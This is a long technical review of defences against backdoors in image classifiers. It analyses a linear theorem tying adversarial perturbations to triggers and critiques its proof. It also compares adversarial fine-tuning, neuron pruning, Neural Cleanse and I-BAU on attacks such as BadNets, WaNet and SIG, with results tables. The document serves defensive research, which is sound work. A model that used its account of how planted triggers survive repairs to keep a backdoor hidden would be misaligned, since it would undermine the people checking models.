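| Model and image | $z_0$ (target) | $z_1$ (true class) | $z_2$ | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
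| Backdoored, before the attack | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Backdoored, after one step | 1.90 | 1.24 | 0.38 | 0 |
| Trigger weight set to zero, after one step | 0.49 | 1.02 | 0.49 | 1 |
| Backdoored, image with $c=0.5$, after one step | 1.17 | 1.13 | 1.64 | 2 |
| The same image after a second step | 2.76 | 0.30 | 2.14 | 0 |

The attack moves the image into the target class, and the trigger coordinate contributes 80% of the winning score. But the perturbation is at an angle of 51 degrees to the trigger, and its trigger component alone would raise $z_0$ only to 1.52, below class 1's original score of 2. The attack succeeds because it also reduces the evidence for class 1. Without the trigger weight, a step of the same length leaves the image in its true class.

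*Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024), a textbook, shows that a small perturbation is enough to change a linear classifier's decision when the score is small compared with the length of the weight vector. Here the target class starts 2 points behind the true class with or without the backdoor. The trigger weight increases the length of the difference between the two classes' weight vectors from 2.83 to 4.90, so the distance to the target's boundary shrinks from 0.71 to 0.41, while the distance to class 2's boundary stays at 0.71.

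The last two rows start from an image that also contains some evidence for class 2. The boundary with class 2 is now only 0.35 away, closer than the boundary with the target class, and the first step ends in class 2. A second step of the same length moves the image into the target class. The backdoor is identical in both cases, so whether it shows up in the count depends on the image's ordinary resemblance to other classes and on the budget. This is at least consistent with the explanation suggested earlier for the ResNet-18 of Abad and colleagues.

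### The linear theorem

Mu, Niu and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Fine-tuning for Backdoor Defense*, an earlier version of their paper, offer a theorem about linear classifiers in support of their observation. The classifier has $K$ classes and a weight vector $w_j$ for each, and the score of class $j$ is the inner product $\langle w_j,x\rangle$. Training minimizes the cross-entropy loss plus a penalty $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}|W|^2$ on the size of all the weights. The theorem assumes the following:

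- Every training image has length 1, and the images span only part of the pixel space, a subspace $\mathcal S$.
- The trigger adds one fixed pattern $P$ to any image, $x^t=x+P$, and $P$ is perpendicular to $\mathcal S$.
- The attacker adds $P$ to $q$ images that already belong to the target class $l$ and keeps their labels.
- A classifier trained without the trigger gives every training image's true class a score at least $\tau$ higher than any other class. This $\tau$ is the margin, and it must be at least $\sqrt2\,q|P|^2/\lambda$.
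- The perturbation $r$ has length at most $\delta$, which is small enough that no class other than the target can overtake the true one.

Write $r_P$ for the part of $r$ that lies along the trigger. The theorem then states

$$\frac{|r_P|}{|r|}\;\ge\;\frac{(\sqrt2-1)\,q|P|^2}{\sqrt{(\sqrt2-1)^2q^2|P|^4+\bigl(q|P|^2+\sqrt2K/(e^\tau+K)\bigr)^2}}.$$

The left side is the cosine of the angle between the perturbation and the trigger. As the margin grows, the term with $e^\tau$ disappears, $q|P|^2$ cancels, and the right side approaches

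$$\frac{\sqrt2-1}{\sqrt{(\sqrt2-1)^2+1}}=\sin 22.5^\circ\approx 0.38.$$

The bound never exceeds this value, so it cannot guarantee an angle smaller than 67.5 degrees. With ten classes, the bound is 0.36 when $q|P|^2=1$ and the margin is 5, and 0.05 when $q|P|^2=0.1$ and the margin is 2.

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, and two random directions in that many dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so a cosine of 0.38 is far above chance. But at that cosine, only 15% of the perturbation's squared length lies along the trigger, which hardly supports Mu and colleagues' conclusion that the perturbation is "very similar" to the trigger. Niu and colleagues restated the theorem in 2024 with the same bound and drew the same conclusion.

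The defence may not need such a close resemblance. In the three-class example, the perturbation was 51 degrees from the trigger, but most of its effect still came from the trigger weight.

A more serious limitation is that the theorem describes a universal, targeted attack, in which a single $r$, added to every image, raises the target's score above all the others. The experiments used untargeted attacks on one image at a time. The theorem therefore can't explain why an untargeted attack would end up in the target class, only what happens once an attack is heading there. The two kinds of attack give different results even in the three-class example, where the best universal perturbation toward class 0 has a cosine of 0.85 with the trigger, compared with 0.63 for the untargeted step.

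### How far the proof goes

The proof first splits the trained weights into a part that acts on ordinary images and a part that acts on the trigger. In each class's weight vector, $w_j=w_{\parallel,j}+u_jP$, $u_j$ measures how strongly the trigger counts for or against class $j$. Training makes $u_l$ positive and every other $u_j$ zero or negative.

Let $\alpha$ be the average of $u_l-u_{y_i}$ over the images outside the target class, where $y_i$ is the true class of image $i$, and let $v$ be the average of $w_{\parallel,l}-w_{\parallel,y_i}$. Since the scores are linear, the best perturbation points along $\alpha P+v$, so

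$$\frac{|r_P|}{|r|}=\frac{\alpha|P|}{\sqrt{\alpha^2|P|^2+|v|^2}}.$$

The perturbation follows the trigger to the extent that the trigger changes the scores more steeply than ordinary evidence for the target class does.

To get a number from this, Mu and colleagues need a lower bound on $\alpha$ and an upper bound on $|v|$, but their proof of these bounds has gaps. It compares the trained weights with those of a clean classifier with an added trigger weight, and it assumes that the loss on each poisoned image falls in proportion to that weight without limit. But cross-entropy can't fall below zero, and these images already belong to the target class, so if the clean classifier has a large margin on them, their loss is already almost zero.

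The next step uses the penalty to turn a difference in loss into a distance between weights, but it leaves out a factor of ½. Restoring that factor lowers the guaranteed trigger weight from $0.29\,q|P|^2/\lambda$ to zero. The final formula also follows from the earlier lines only if $|P|=1$, which would make the trigger as large as the image. The printed proof therefore doesn't establish the theorem's value of 0.38.

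There is a simpler way to see when the trigger weight will be large. At the minimum of the average loss over $n$ training images, the gradient is zero, and only poisoned images have any component along $P$. This gives

$$u_l=\frac{1}{\lambda n}\sum_{i\ \text{poisoned}}(1-p_i),$$

where $p_i$ is the probability that the trained model gives the target class on poisoned image $i$. If the attacker poisons images of the target class, the model can recognise them without the trigger, so $1-p_i$ is small and the trigger gets little weight. If the attacker relabels images of other classes, the ordinary evidence points to the wrong answer, and the trigger weight has to grow until it outweighs that evidence. The linear account is therefore more convincing for relabelled poison than for the case in the theorem. The same reasoning fits the earlier finding that SIG, which keeps correct labels, needs more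 poisoned images.

*Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (2025) considers a poisoned sample whose direction is one along which the clean data have zero mean and zero variance. The best linear classifier then treats clean inputs exactly as it would without the poison. This confirms that a linear model's output can change steeply along a direction that ordinary test images never expose.

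*When Stronger Triggers Backfire* (2026) calculates how much of a learned classifier lies along the trigger in an idealised, high-dimensional setting. The amount is proportional to $s/(c_0+c_1s^2)$, where $s$ is the trigger's strength during training and $c_0$ and $c_1$ are positive constants, so it rises and then falls as $s$ grows. A strong trigger can produce the target label even when the classifier gives it little weight. If deep networks behave similarly, a conspicuous trigger could leave a shallower slope for PGD to find than a faint one, which might partly explain why visible triggers did poorly in some of the counts. Nobody has tested this on those models.

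### Backdoor neurons

The argument is weaker for deep networks than for the linear model. In the linear model, the penalty removes any weight in directions that no training image uses, so the trigger is the only steep direction outside the ordinary images. *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (2023) shows that when the training data lie in a subspace, two-layer networks still have large gradients perpendicular to it, and under certain conditions a single perpendicular direction can flip the label of any data point. These steep directions arise without an attacker, so a perturbation could follow one of them instead of the trigger.

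For deep networks, Mu and colleagues conjecture, without proof, that planting a backdoor creates "backdoor neurons" that respond to the trigger and push the prediction toward the target class. An adversarial attack searches for changes that raise the loss, and activating these neurons does so effectively, so the attack tends to activate them. In 2022 they concluded from the feature distances that adversarial examples and triggered images activate the same neurons. In 2024 they wrote more cautiously that both "tend to activate" the same ones.

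There is reasonable evidence that such neurons exist. Niu and colleagues compare two methods of removing neurons from backdoored CIFAR-10 models. Fine-pruning, which removes neurons that are mostly inactive on clean images, left the attack success rate between 66% and 99%. Adversarial neuron pruning, which selects neurons by how sensitive the model is to small changes in their weights, lowered it to between 0.6% and 1.8%, with clean accuracy still above 92%. The backdoor evidently depends on neurons that can be removed, although they need not be inactive on clean images.

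Adversarial examples don't necessarily use the same neurons as the trigger. Two patterns can lead to the same class through largely different neurons, as the reconstructed trigger for the face recogniser in Neural Cleanse showed.

A tester who knows the trigger could check the conjecture directly by comparing ordinary images with their triggered copies to find the neurons that respond to the trigger. The tester would then measure those neurons on adversarial examples that the model assigns to the target class, on adversarial examples that it assigns to other classes, and on ordinary photographs of the target class. If the conjecture is right, the first group should activate the neurons much more than the other two, even before the last layers.

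Activation alone would show only a correlation. The tester should also disable the neurons and run PGD again from the original images. If the backdoor explains the preference for the target class, the share of adversarial examples classified as the target should fall to the level of a comparable clean model, even though PGD still fools the network. Disabling an equal number of other neurons would show whether the effect is specific to the suspected ones.

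The vision-transformer measurements described earlier supply part of this evidence, though they concern a direction in the activations rather than individual neurons. On CIFAR-100, they support the conjecture for BPP and WaNet but not for BadNets, so it may hold for only some backdoors.

### The trigger as a strong feature

In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue that a trigger is not fundamentally different from anything else a classifier learns to recognise. They added hats to cat photographs in ImageNet without changing any labels, and the trained model became more likely to predict "cat" when a hat appeared in another picture. Triggers can also arise without an attacker. Inserting a tennis ball can make an ImageNet model predict "tennis ball", and earlier work found that antlers make CIFAR-10 models more likely to predict "deer".

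They define a feature as any function $\phi$ that assigns 1 to images that have some property and 0 to the rest. To measure its strength, let $g_\phi(k)$ be the model's average output on images with the feature when exactly $k$ training images have it, leaving out the image under test. The strength is

$$s_\phi(k)=g_\phi(k+1)-g_\phi(k),$$

the gain from one more training example. A rare dog breed is a strong feature, because a single extra photograph helps a lot, and grass is a weak one. To estimate the strength of a backdoor, they put a small red square on 1% of CIFAR-10's training images, relabelled these as class 0, and trained 100,000 models on random halves of the data. They then assume that the trigger is the strongest feature in the data set. If some other feature were stronger, they reason, it would make a better trigger.

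Khaddaj and colleagues use this assumption to find poisoned training images, but it also suggests why adversarial perturbations might follow the trigger. If PGD tends to exploit the features that change the output most, and the trigger is the strongest of these, many perturbations should lead to the trigger's target class. By the same reasoning, adversarial examples of a clean CIFAR-10 model should be classified as "deer" more often than as other classes if antlers are a strong enough feature. An even spread across classes in a clean model would count against this explanation, while an uneven one would make it even more important to compare backdoored models with clean ones, which several studies did not do.

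However, this explanation has a gap. Khaddaj and colleagues measure a feature's strength by adding training images, while PGD follows the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. A hat may be a strong feature and still be impossible to draw with pixel changes of 8/255. An attack limited to small changes will exploit only features that are both influential and easy to imitate.

### Fixed patterns, changing patterns and warps

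Of the five common attacks, SIG fits the linear theorem best because it adds the same stripes to every image and poisons only the target class. BadNets is close, but its patch replaces pixels, so the change depends on the original pixels. Blend also fades the original image slightly. The input-aware attack produces a different pattern for each image, so it has no single $P$, which the theorem requires.

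Warping, the trigger used in WaNet, fits even less well because it violates both assumptions about $P$. Suppose a warp moves everything one pixel to the right. The pixels at an edge get darker if the image is dark on the left and bright on the right, and brighter if the sides are reversed. Over many photographs these changes largely cancel, which leaves a linear classifier with hardly any fixed direction to associate with the target class. A slightly warped photograph also looks much like other photographs, so the change is unlikely to be perpendicular to the space of ordinary images.

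The measured feature distances are contrary to what one would expect from the theorem. They shrank by 67% for WaNet, which the theorem doesn't cover, and by only 17% for BadNets, from 102.58 to 85.11. SIG and Blend were in between, at about 40%. Mu and colleagues used different networks for the fixed triggers and for WaNet, so this order isn't conclusive, but it doesn't support the idea that the linear theorem explains the results.

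The other two accounts can accommodate a warp. Khaddaj and colleagues' definition covers any property that a function can detect, and a deep network can contain neurons that respond to bent edges wherever they occur. A linear argument might still work for a warp if it were applied to the features of later layers. The single trigger direction found in vision transformers suggests that a warp may shift those features in roughly the same way for every image, even though it changes each image's pixels differently. The theorem would then have to apply to those features, and the argument would also have to show that a small change to the pixels can produce the shift.

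Even when the trigger is a fixed patch, an $\ell_\infty$ perturbation can't align closely with it. A 3 by 3 colour patch covers only 27 of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image, so if the perturbation changes every value by the same magnitude, its cosine with the patch can't exceed about 0.09.

A faint trigger may fit entirely within the perturbation budget, in which case a triggered image that fools the model is itself an adversarial example. Wei uses this fact in *Shared Adversarial Unlearning* to derive a bound on the risk from the backdoor. But Mądry and colleagues showed, by restarting PGD, that an image can have many unrelated adversarial perturbations, so PGD may return one that doesn't involve the trigger.

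## Fine-tuning the model on its own adversarial examples

Adversarial examples can stand in for the trigger even if they resemble it only loosely, as long as training on them weakens the backdoor. The simplest repair of this kind requires a clean set and goes through three steps once. Mu and colleagues proposed it in 2022, and Niu and colleagues call it adversarial fine-tuning (AFT) in their 2024 paper. Both groups also describe a version that repeats the steps when no clean set exists.

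1. For each clean image $x_i$ with true class $y_i$, run an untargeted adversarial attack on the backdoored model, whose weights are $\theta'$. This gives an adversarial example $\tilde x_i$.
2. Starting from $\theta'$, fine-tune the model on the adversarial examples, using the true classes as labels:

$$\theta^c=\arg\min_\theta\;\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m L(\tilde x_i,\,y_i;\,\theta).$$

3. Fine-tune the result on the original clean images.

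Step 2 removes most of the backdoor but lowers accuracy on ordinary images, and step 3 is meant to restore that accuracy. In an early version of the method, the attack in step 1 did not keep pixel values between 0 and 1, so some of the training images contained colours that no photograph could have. Mu and colleagues left out this limit because they found that the defence worked better without it.

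The defender computes all the adversarial examples before fine-tuning starts. Ordinary adversarial training recomputes them as the model changes. When it is used to train a model from scratch on poisoned data, it doesn't reliably prevent a backdoor.

### Why the labels have to come from many classes

The attacker linked the trigger to the target class by training the network on many triggered images, all labeled as that class. If the adversarial examples activate the backdoor, step 2 trains the network on backdoor-activating images labeled with every possible class, so the trigger no longer indicates any one class.

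The three-class example from the previous section shows how this works. The adversarial example of the class 1 image was $\tilde x=(0.19,\,0.62,\,0.19,\,0.38)$, where the last number is the amount of trigger. The backdoored model gives it probabilities of 0.58, 0.30 and 0.13 for classes 0, 1 and 2. One step of gradient descent at learning rate 1, with the true label, changes the weights of each class $j$ to

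$$w_j\;\leftarrow\;w_j-(p_j-\mathbf 1[j=1])\,\tilde x,$$

where $\mathbf 1[j=1]$ is 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. The target class's trigger weight falls from 4.00 to $4-0.58\times0.38\approx3.78$. Class 1's trigger weight rises from 0 to $0.70\times0.38\approx0.27$.

The same calculation for other training images, each with its true label, gives the following changes.

| Training image | Amount of trigger | Change in the target's trigger weight | Change in class 1's trigger weight |
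|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary image of class 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Its adversarial example, budget 0.2 | 0.13 | −0.03 | +0.04 |
| Its adversarial example, budget 0.6 | 0.38 | −0.22 | +0.27 |
| Adversarial example that lands in class 2, budget 0.6 | 0.23 | −0.07 | +0.17 |
| Image with the real trigger | 1 | −0.87 | +0.88 |

An ordinary image contains no trigger, so training a linear model on it leaves the trigger weights unchanged. Training on the adversarial example has about a quarter of the effect of training on the real trigger. Even an adversarial example that the model assigns to a class other than the target weakens the backdoor a little, because its perturbation still contains some of the trigger. The share of adversarial examples that reach the target class is therefore only a rough guide to how well the repair will work.

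After this one step, the model classifies the adversarial example correctly, with a score of 1.66 for class 1 against 1.55 for the target. But it still classifies the fully triggered image as the target, by 3.42 to 2.70, so a defender who checks only adversarial accuracy would stop fine-tuning too early.

After a second step on the same example, the model classifies the triggered image of class 1 correctly, with a score of 3.24 for class 1 and 3.01 for the target class. It still classifies a triggered image of class 2 as the target, by 3.44 to 1.86, because it has not been trained on any adversarial example labeled class 2. If the defender kept training on class 1 alone, the trigger would gradually become evidence for class 1, and the model would still have a backdoor, with class 1 as the new target.

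The target's trigger weight is still 3.62 after the second step. Class 1 improves mostly because the model relies more on the ordinary evidence for that class, so the attack success rate (ASR) can be low even when the trigger weight is largely intact.

### Results with 5% clean data

Mu and colleagues tested the method on models whose training data were 10% poisoned. The clean set was a random 5% of the clean training data, which is 2,500 images for CIFAR-10. They compared it with five other repairs that used the same amount of clean data:

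- plain fine-tuning on the clean images
- fine-pruning and adversarial neuron pruning, both described in the previous section
- neural attention distillation (NAD), which fine-tunes one copy of the model on clean images and then trains the backdoored model to match that copy's attention maps in the intermediate layers
- Neural Cleanse, which reconstructs the trigger and trains against it.

The table gives ASR followed by clean accuracy (ACC) on CIFAR-10, in percent. It leaves out fine-pruning, which failed against all five attacks.

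| Backdoor attack | Before | Plain fine-tuning | NAD | Neural Cleanse | Neuron pruning | Adversarial fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 100.00 / 94.67 | 6.53 / 85.82 | 2.17 / 88.09 | 0.83 / 93.73 | 1.66 / 93.39 | 1.09 / 94.20 |
| Blend | 100.00 / 94.63 | 11.31 / 87.53 | 1.60 / 90.13 | 0.63 / 93.28 | 1.81 / 92.03 | 0.93 / 93.98 |
| SIG | 98.96 / 94.81 | 4.14 / 87.34 | 4.59 / 90.26 | 1.79 / 92.23 | 1.27 / 92.48 | 1.39 / 93.35 |
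| Input-aware | 99.24 / 94.65 | 8.77 / 94.00 | 4.59 / 94.23 | 99.24 / 94.65 | 1.36 / 93.42 | 1.12 / 93.01 |
| WaNet | 99.50 / 94.15 | 12.80 / 93.42 | 8.37 / 94.02 | 99.50 / 94.15 | 0.62 / 93.36 | 0.46 / 94.32 |

Adversarial fine-tuning reduces the success rate of every attack to below 1.5% and lowers accuracy by at most 1.7 points. It does much better than plain fine-tuning and NAD. Neuron pruning gives success rates within a point of adversarial fine-tuning's for all five attacks, but its accuracy is lower for four of them.

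Trigger reconstruction still works better than adversarial fine-tuning where the trigger is a fixed pattern. On CIFAR-10, Neural Cleanse leaves a lower ASR for BadNets and Blend, although the gap for BadNets is only about two dozen test images. On GTSRB, it lowers the ASR for BadNets to 0.12% with an accuracy of 96.78%, compared with 0.47% and 94.43% for adversarial fine-tuning, and it also does slightly better against SIG. For the input-aware and WaNet models, it leaves the figures unchanged on both data sets because it finds no trigger to remove.

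The next table covers the other tests in the same paper. The "all-to-all" rows use CIFAR-10, and the last column shows the lowest ASR among the five competing methods.

| Test | Backdoor attack | ASR before | ASR after adversarial fine-tuning | Change in ACC (points) | Best competing ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTSRB | BadNets | 100.00 | 0.47 | −4.59 | 0.12 (Neural Cleanse) |
| GTSRB | Blend | 99.92 | 1.72 | −4.82 | 2.68 (neuron pruning) |
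| GTSRB | SIG | 95.81 | 1.78 | −4.51 | 1.32 (Neural Cleanse) |
| GTSRB | Input-aware | 99.84 | 0.99 | −2.59 | 1.68 (neuron pruning) |
| GTSRB | WaNet | 98.78 | 0.47 | −2.41 | 0.94 (neuron pruning) |
| Tiny-ImageNet | BadNets | 99.89 | 1.65 | +0.24 | 0.85 (NAD) |
| Tiny-ImageNet | Blend | 99.70 | 1.19 | −0.93 | 0.61 (neuron pruning) |
| Tiny-ImageNet | SIG | 99.74 | 4.12 | −1.52 | 4.13 (Neural Cleanse) |
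| Tiny-ImageNet | WaNet | 99.92 | 5.32 | −0.24 | 16.98 (neuron pruning) |
| All-to-all | BadNets | 94.41 | 0.62 | −0.79 | 0.69 (neuron pruning) |
| All-to-all | Blend | 87.94 | 0.68 | −1.24 | 1.24 (neuron pruning) |
| All-to-all | SIG | 84.34 | 1.01 | −1.14 | 0.87 (neuron pruning) |
| All-to-all | Input-aware | 92.72 | 0.75 | −1.12 | 1.09 (neuron pruning) |
| All-to-all | WaNet | 93.47 | 0.80 | −1.04 | 0.99 (neuron pruning) |

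Adversarial fine-tuning has the lowest ASR in 11 of the 19 combinations, often by a small margin. Its clearest win is against WaNet on Tiny-ImageNet, where no other method gets the ASR below 16%. Neural Cleanse fails against every all-to-all attack because no single class attracts all the triggered images. Adversarial fine-tuning doesn't look for such a class, so it works about as well against all-to-all attacks as against attacks with a single target.

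Adversarial fine-tuning reduces accuracy more on GTSRB than on the other data sets. For BadNets, Blend and SIG, the error rate on ordinary signs rises from about 1% to between 5% and 6%. The 2024 paper adds a comparison with I-BAU, which searches for a perturbation that fools the model on many images at once and trains the model against it. On GTSRB, I-BAU kept accuracy above 97% for all five attacks and lowered the input-aware attack's success rate to 0.06%. On CIFAR-10, it did worse than adversarial fine-tuning on both accuracy and attack success rate.

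Niu and colleagues also tested adversarial fine-tuning on full-size photographs from ten ImageNet classes. It left the attack success rate (ASR) between 0.48% and 1.69% and lowered accuracy by 1.5 to 4.6 points. Plain fine-tuning left ASR at 95.84% for BadNets and 63.56% for SIG. The ImageNet experiments are new, but the paper's figures for adversarial fine-tuning on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB are the same as the earlier ones, so those figures don't count as a repeat.

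None of these tables gives recovery accuracy, the share of triggered images that the fine-tuned model assigns to their true class. The toy example suggests that it would classify many of them correctly, because training also raises the true class's score.

### Settings chosen for each attack

The comparison has a serious problem because Mu and colleagues chose the perturbation settings separately for each backdoor attack. A defender who doesn't know which attack was used can't choose the perturbation budget this way.

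The defender can't find the right budget by trial and error either. With only clean images, the defender can measure clean accuracy and adversarial accuracy, but measuring ASR requires the trigger. Two budgets might give similar clean and adversarial accuracy even though one of them leaves the backdoor working.

The choice of budget can matter a great deal. In the three-class example, reducing it from 0.6 to 0.2 cuts the effect on the target's trigger weight to an eighth. Raising it to 1.5 lowers that weight by 0.92 in one step, but the adversarial image then retains hardly any evidence for class 1. Training on that image also teaches the model to treat evidence for class 0 as evidence for class 1, which would reduce accuracy on ordinary images.

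The published ASR values could therefore be close to the best the method can do, and better than a defender should expect. Without the settings, readers can't tell how much the tuning helped. If the settings were similar for all five attacks, the objection would be much weaker. A fairer test would choose one budget using some attacks and apply it unchanged to others.

The clean set also makes the defense's task easier, because it comes from the backdoored model's own training data. Someone who downloads a model would often have to collect images elsewhere.

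### Adversarial examples or just more training

Any further training can weaken a backdoor, so the drop in ASR has to be compared with the drop from the same amount of training without adversarial examples. The plain fine-tuning column is the closest control. For WaNet on CIFAR-10, ASR is 12.80% after plain fine-tuning and 0.46% after fine-tuning on adversarial examples, which suggests that ordinary training accounts for most of the drop and the adversarial examples for the rest.

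However, the two procedures probably didn't use matching settings. Adversarial fine-tuning ends by training on the same clean images as plain fine-tuning, yet its final accuracy for BadNets is 94.20%, compared with 85.82% for plain fine-tuning. The adversarial step is unlikely to explain this gap, since it harms accuracy, but a different learning rate or number of steps could.

The networks may also differ. Plain fine-tuning causes a drop of 7 to 9 points for BadNets, Blend and SIG, but less than a point for the other two attacks. An earlier version of the paper used a small WideResNet for exactly those three attacks and a ResNet-18 for the other two. The final version describes a ResNet-18 for all five, but the pattern makes it doubtful that every figure comes from the same set-up.

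*Prototype Guided Backdoor Defense* (2025), from another group, reports results for plain fine-tuning on CIFAR-10 against the same five attacks, which show how much the control depends on such choices. The table again gives ASR followed by clean accuracy after the repair.

| Backdoor attack | Plain fine-tuning, Mu and colleagues | Plain fine-tuning, *Prototype Guided Backdoor Defense* |
|---|---|---|
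| BadNets | 6.53 / 85.82 | 8.43 / 92.66 |
| Blend | 11.31 / 87.53 | 92.40 / 93.47 |
| SIG | 4.14 / 87.34 | 83.87 / 93.51 |
| Input-aware | 8.77 / 94.00 | 84.44 / 93.05 |
| WaNet | 12.80 / 93.42 | 18.37 / 93.39 |

The gentler plain fine-tuning in the 2025 study barely weakened Blend, SIG and the input-aware attack. If adversarial fine-tuning was equally gentle, as its high accuracy suggests, nearly all of its effect on these three attacks must have come from the adversarial examples. The evidence is weaker for BadNets and WaNet, because plain fine-tuning mostly removes them in both studies. The 2025 study also tested FT-SAM, which fine-tunes the model toward weights where small changes barely affect the loss. Without any adversarial images, FT-SAM lowered WaNet to 0.12% and BadNets to 1.14%, but it left Blend at 49.67% and SIG at 37.50%.

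*Fine-Tuning Is All You Need to Mitigate Backdoor Attacks* (2022) argues that fine-tuning, or a specially designed version called super-fine-tuning, is enough in most cases. It acknowledges that conventional fine-tuning doesn't always work when a user adapts a backdoored model to a new task. A method credited with a low ASR should at least beat a well-tuned version of this simple baseline.

The ablation in Niu and colleagues' 2024 paper starts from the looped version of the method and adds three components, one at a time and then together. It never removes the adversarial examples, so it doesn't show how much they contribute. A proper test would keep the number of steps and the learning rate fixed and compare four sets of training images: clean images, images with random noise the same size as the adversarial perturbations, adversarial examples made on a clean model, and adversarial examples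 made on the backdoored model. If the last set removed the backdoor much better than the third, the improvement would have to come from something specific to the backdoored model.

For the input-aware attack, the tables of Mu and colleagues give exactly the same ASR and accuracy with a clean set as without one on CIFAR-10, on GTSRB and in the all-to-all test, although the two procedures differ. Three exact matches are unlikely to be a coincidence, so these experiments in particular need repeating.

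### Related tests from 2025 and 2026

Three later studies tested related repairs, though none of them reran the exact procedure. Their results are mixed.

In Sun and colleagues' CLIP experiments, training on the universal perturbation was no better on average than plain fine-tuning, which left a mean attack success rate of 52.91%, calculated from their figures for the six attacks. Training on the perturbation worked better than plain fine-tuning against WaNet, BadNets and BadCLIP, but worse against Blend, SIG and BadEncoder. After the repair, the attacker's target was still among the model's top ten predictions for 81% of triggered images.

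This result is discouraging, but it is only loosely comparable with AFT. Sun and colleagues adjusted only selected neurons, making them respond similarly to perturbed and unperturbed images, and the plain fine-tuning used ten times as much data.

Abad and colleagues came closer to AFT when repairing ResNet-18 and VGG-19 models. They knew the trigger, so they could measure the average change it makes in the network's features. For each image, they then searched for a perturbation that pushes the features in that direction and also raises the target class's score. They fine-tuned the model on these perturbed images with the true labels. After fine-tuning, the perturbations still succeeded on more than 95% of CIFAR-10 images for models backdoored with BadNets, Blend and WaNet. For the input-aware attack, their success rate fell to about chance on CIFAR-10 but not on CIFAR-100.

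These perturbations should be better stand-ins than untargeted ones, because the search targets the backdoor directly. The failure may have more to do with the size of the perturbations. The budget was 32/255 per pixel, four times the usual 8/255, and learning to resist such large changes on new images is hard even for a model without a backdoor. When Abad and colleagues did the same kind of fine-tuning with the original trigger, its ASR fell close to chance for the three attacks. A defender most needs to know whether the original trigger still worked after training on the perturbations, and their account is unclear about this.

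The more favourable evidence comes from *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (2025). The method computes one perturbation per class in the network's internal representation rather than in the pixels. It normally identifies the attacker's target class and fine-tunes with only that class's perturbation. In an ablation, the researchers skipped the identification and picked a class at random at each training step. The attack success rate generally fell to a similar level, but the model lost more accuracy. Exceptions included the input-aware attack on Tiny-ImageNet, with a success rate of 17.26%, and Blend on GTSRB, with 20.23%.

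A repair can evidently work even when many of its perturbations lead to classes other than the target, so the low target-class shares in some of the earlier counts matter less for AFT. Perturbations that don't activate the backdoor still reduce accuracy, however. Later methods therefore try to select the useful examples, for instance by keeping only those that fool the original and repaired models in the same way.

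## Unlearning only the adversarial examples that the old and new models share

Training on perturbations that don't exploit the backdoor makes the model more resistant to small changes in general, but lowers its accuracy on ordinary images. Niu and colleagues accept the lower accuracy in their 2024 method because they also want that resistance. A defender who only wants to remove a backdoor loses accuracy without gaining anything they need.

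Two methods narrow the choice of perturbations. I-BAU searches for a single perturbation that works on every image, as a patch does. Shared Adversarial Unlearning (SAU) computes a separate perturbation for each image, but searches for ones that mislead the backdoored model and the model being repaired in the same way.

### One perturbation for every image

Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Unlearning of Backdoors via Implicit Hypergradient*, add the same perturbation $\delta$ to all $n$ clean images and try to solve

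$$\min_\theta\;\max_{\|\delta\|\le C}\;H(\delta,\theta),\qquad H(\delta,\theta)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n L(x_i+\delta,\,y_i;\,\theta).$$

The inner problem is to find the pattern that does the most damage across the whole set, and the outer problem is to change the weights so that this pattern stops working. The loss includes only the true classes, so the defender doesn't have to guess the target class. Zeng and colleagues treat Neural Cleanse as a special case that solves the two problems separately.

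The obvious procedure is to compute a universal perturbation, train against it and repeat. In 20 runs against BadNets on CIFAR-10, the attack success rate (ASR) fell slowly and erratically, and results varied widely between runs. Zeng and colleagues give two reasons. The standard algorithm for universal perturbations adds up perturbations computed for single images, and these can cancel each other out. Also, alternating between search and training is justified only if the search finds the optimal perturbation, which it doesn't in practice.

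I-BAU corrects for the second of these problems. When the weights change, the most damaging perturbation changes too. Write $\delta(\theta)$ for the perturbation that the search returns for weights $\theta$. By the chain rule, the gradient of the resulting loss is

$$\nabla_\theta H(\delta(\theta),\theta)\;+\;(\nabla\delta(\theta))^{\top}\,\nabla_\delta H(\delta(\theta),\theta).$$

The term on the left is ordinary training on perturbed images. The term on the right, which the simple procedure leaves out, accounts for how the perturbation responds to the new weights. Zeng and colleagues call the sum the implicit hypergradient, because they get the response from the implicit function theorem:

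$$\nabla\delta(\theta)=-\bigl(\nabla^2_{\delta}H\bigr)^{-1}\,\nabla^2_{\delta\theta}H .$$

A few rounds of an iterative solver are enough to approximate it.

The derivation is a little awkward because the formula for $\nabla\delta$ holds where $\nabla_\delta H=0$, and there the correction is zero. The correction matters only when the search stops early or ends at the edge of the budget, where the formula is an approximation. Zeng and colleagues defend the approximation by noting that second-order optimization methods tolerate inaccurate second derivatives. Their experiments are more persuasive. ASR fell quickly and smoothly, and a single update could suppress BadNets.

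I-BAU is also fast. On CIFAR-10, it took an average of 6.8 seconds to bring ASR below 20%, compared with 385 seconds for Neural Cleanse. On GTSRB, I-BAU took 7.8 seconds, while Neural Cleanse took 1,865 seconds because it has to search all 43 classes.

With 5,000 clean images, I-BAU lowered the ASR of seven triggers on CIFAR-10 from at least 98% to between 3.42% and 18.30%. Against an all-to-all attack, it lowered ASR from 85.02% to 10.46%, but accuracy fell by 6 points. Zeng and colleagues took these CIFAR-10 figures when I-BAU's accuracy had dropped to that of the best competing defence, so longer or shorter training would have given different values. On GTSRB, ASR ended between 0.04% and 5.11%, and accuracy rose.

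A shared pattern should also be easier to unlearn from few images. For linear models, Zeng and colleagues bound the error on new images without the factor of $\sqrt d$ that appears in the corresponding bound for separate perturbations. This factor is about 55 for images with $d=3{,}072$ pixel values.

I-BAU's weak point is its assumption that one $\delta$ works for every image. That assumption suits triggers that are patches or blended pictures, but the input-aware attack trains the model specifically to violate it. When Wei and colleagues tested I-BAU on CIFAR-10, the input-aware trigger still worked on 63.36% of images with 10% of the data poisoned, but on only 7.63% with 5% poisoned. Violating the assumption evidently doesn't always defeat I-BAU, and a result from one model can be misleading.

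### Which adversarial examples could be triggered images

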